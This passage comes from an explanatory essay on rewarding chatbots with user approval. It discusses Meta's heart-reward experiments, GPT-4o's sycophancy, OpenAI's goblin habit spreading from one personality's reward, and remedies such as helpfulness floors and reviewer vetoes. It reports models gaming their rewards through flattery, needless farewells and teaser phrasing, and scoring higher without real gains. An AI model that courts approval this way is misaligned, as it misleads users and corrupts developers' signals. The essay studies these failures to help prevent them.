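Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, which is strong evidence that the reward model could predict hearts. Even with so few versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99.

But the correlation would be just as high if every extra heart came from flattery. If users give more hearts to a warm but wrong answer than to a dry but correct one, a reward model that predicts hearts perfectly will score the wrong answer higher, and an A/B test that counts hearts will confirm the prediction.

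None of those ten versions had been trained directly on hearts, either. Training a policy to raise its score favors replies that the reward model overrates, so the reward model's past accuracy may not last. Here its forecast was close for the larger weight, but for the smaller weight it predicted a gain of 18%, nearly twice the actual gain.

### What a small weight bought

The smaller weight produced about 35% of the larger one's gain in hearts and 28% of its loss in helpfulness, so the benefit and the harm shrank by similar amounts on those two measures. But it also produced about 62% of the increase in "bye" and all of the increase in safety violations. Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes from this version and considered it a healthy balance. The case for releasing it was not very strong, since its true gain in hearts could have been close to zero.

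Meta's ordinary tests detected part of the damage before any live user saw the new versions. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the tests could show this because they relied on annotators' judgements, which hearts had not influenced. The farewells were harder to find because the rate of hearts rose in the A/B test, which gave no sign of a problem. The researchers noticed them by reading conversations, a method they concede does not scale and could miss subtler changes.

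At both OpenAI and Cursor, people found the problem by looking at something other than the reward. OpenAI's ordinary tests also looked good, so the only warning before release came from people who had talked to the model. Cursor's engineers tracked how often their model edited code, which showed them that it was asking too many questions.

### User signals after the rollback

OpenAI kept using user feedback but, according to the article that Low reproduces, adjusted its training so that these signals would not become too powerful. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less agreeable than GPT-4o, and so many users complained about its colder tone that Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

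In December 2025, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said it should top LM Arena. One person who had worked on GPT-4o called the effect of such signals on daily use a "wow" bump. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, which lets it make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable.

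OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the company took into account some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and 5.2. In March, OpenAI said in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that an update to ChatGPT's most-used model "directly reflects user feedback" on things like tone and conversational flow. OpenAI could have done this without a reward based on ratings, because staff can read complaints and decide what to fix, as Cursor does in its outer loop.

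Later that month, OpenAI updated the same model again to reduce what it called teaser-style phrasing, such as "You'll never believe…". TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* compares these endings to clickbait. A reward for keeping people talking could easily produce them, but OpenAI has not said that it used such a reward or explained what caused the phrasing.

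Meta trains its AI characters mainly on annotators' judgments and gives user reactions a smaller role. The training still targets engagement, because Nie and colleagues have the annotators rank replies by how engaging they are, and their stated goal is to get people to use the characters more.

### A reward that spread

OpenAI later had a failure with a reward that did not come from users. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had started to mention goblins and gremlins. The reward for "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered, tended to favour answers that mentioned these creatures. Nerdy conversations produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as other conversations.

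OpenAI had applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality. But during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. Some of the model's own outputs had also become examples for later supervised training, which could also have spread the habit. GPT-5.5 had the habit even though OpenAI never released that model with a Nerdy personality.

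The goblin case suggests that even if a developer rewarded hearts only in casual conversation, where people mostly want company, the resulting habits could still spread to conversations about medicine or money. It also shows that a reward can misfire in this way without user ratings, so developers who replace those ratings with written standards still need to check for odd habits.

### Limiting how far training goes

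The simplest remedy is to give user approval a small weight. Meta's results support this for helpfulness but much less for safety. Developers also need to try several weights, because the right one depends on how widely each reward varies and on what else changed in the same update. A weight that was safe in one update could be too large in the next if the primary reward has become weaker.

Nie and colleagues limit the result of training instead, and their twelfth version shows why. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, but on prompts from internal testers it did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, the number of people engaging with the characters hardly changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The policy had learned to score higher on real users' prompts without becoming more engaging.

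The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning, aims for about 60%, and watches for disagreement between the two sets of prompts. The next three versions did better, but the threshold is only a rough guide because it is based largely on one failure. It also limits the size of a change without checking its direction. A model could win 60% of comparisons by becoming slightly more flattering, and the flattery would add up over several updates.

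### Setting a floor

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply is also helpful enough. Suppose a good answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for predicted hearts, while a needless goodbye scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the developer adds the two scores, the goodbye gets the higher total, 1.3 to 1.1. If hearts count only for replies that score at least 0.7 for helpfulness, the goodbye's total falls to 0.4, while the good answer's stays at 1.1.

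A floor would require both reward models to score the same reply, which is a bigger change than it sounds. In Meta's experiment, each reward had its own set of prompts, so replies to the prompts used for the heart reward got no helpfulness score that could count against a needless goodbye.

Above the floor, the model could still give up helpfulness for hearts. A reply that scored 0.7 and 0.5 would beat the good answer by 1.2 to 1.1, so average helpfulness would probably fall towards the minimum. The floor also can't stop flattery that annotators find helpful. Han and colleagues have not tested the idea, but it seems well worth trying.

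### Waiting for longer-term satisfaction

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. This should help with advice that goes wrong quickly, but how much it helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. If it counts how often people return, HH would have scored well, because its test users came back more often.

Frequent use is a doubtful sign that a chatbot is good for someone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a joint study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. But a developer that rewarded frequent use would reward its chatbot most for the users who, on average, fared worst.

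Asking users whether they are satisfied would be better than counting their visits, but it would not solve everything. Some GPT-4o users were still pleading for the model months after OpenAI acknowledged its sycophancy. They were a small and unusually attached group, but their approval lasted for months.

Han and colleagues warn that long-term outcomes such as retention are hard to predict from particular responses. OpenAI was also releasing a major update to GPT-4o every two or three months, so the results of a survey after three months would often arrive too late to help decide whether to release the next one. Long-term surveys are therefore more useful for checking which quick signals to trust than as a direct reward.

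### Letting reviewers block a release

OpenAI also promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. This remedy fits the April failure best, because the testers had noticed something wrong but could not stop the release. Its value depends on whether managers will accept a delay when competitors are gaining. In December 2025, executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2, according to the article in Low, though it does not say that they were worried about sycophancy.

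Reviewers can also be wrong. They may dislike a friendly tone that users have good reason to want, and OpenAI does not say how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. A veto would be easier to defend if an objection led to a quick measurement before the final decision.

For example, reviewers could read replies from the old and new versions without knowing which was which, and mark those that flattered the user. If the share of flattering replies had risen from 5% to 10%, a sample of about 430 replies from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At a minute per reply, two people could read them all in a day. The replies should come from conversations where flattery does most harm, such as those about relationships, health and risky plans, because an average over all of ChatGPT's uses could hide a large change in a few of them.
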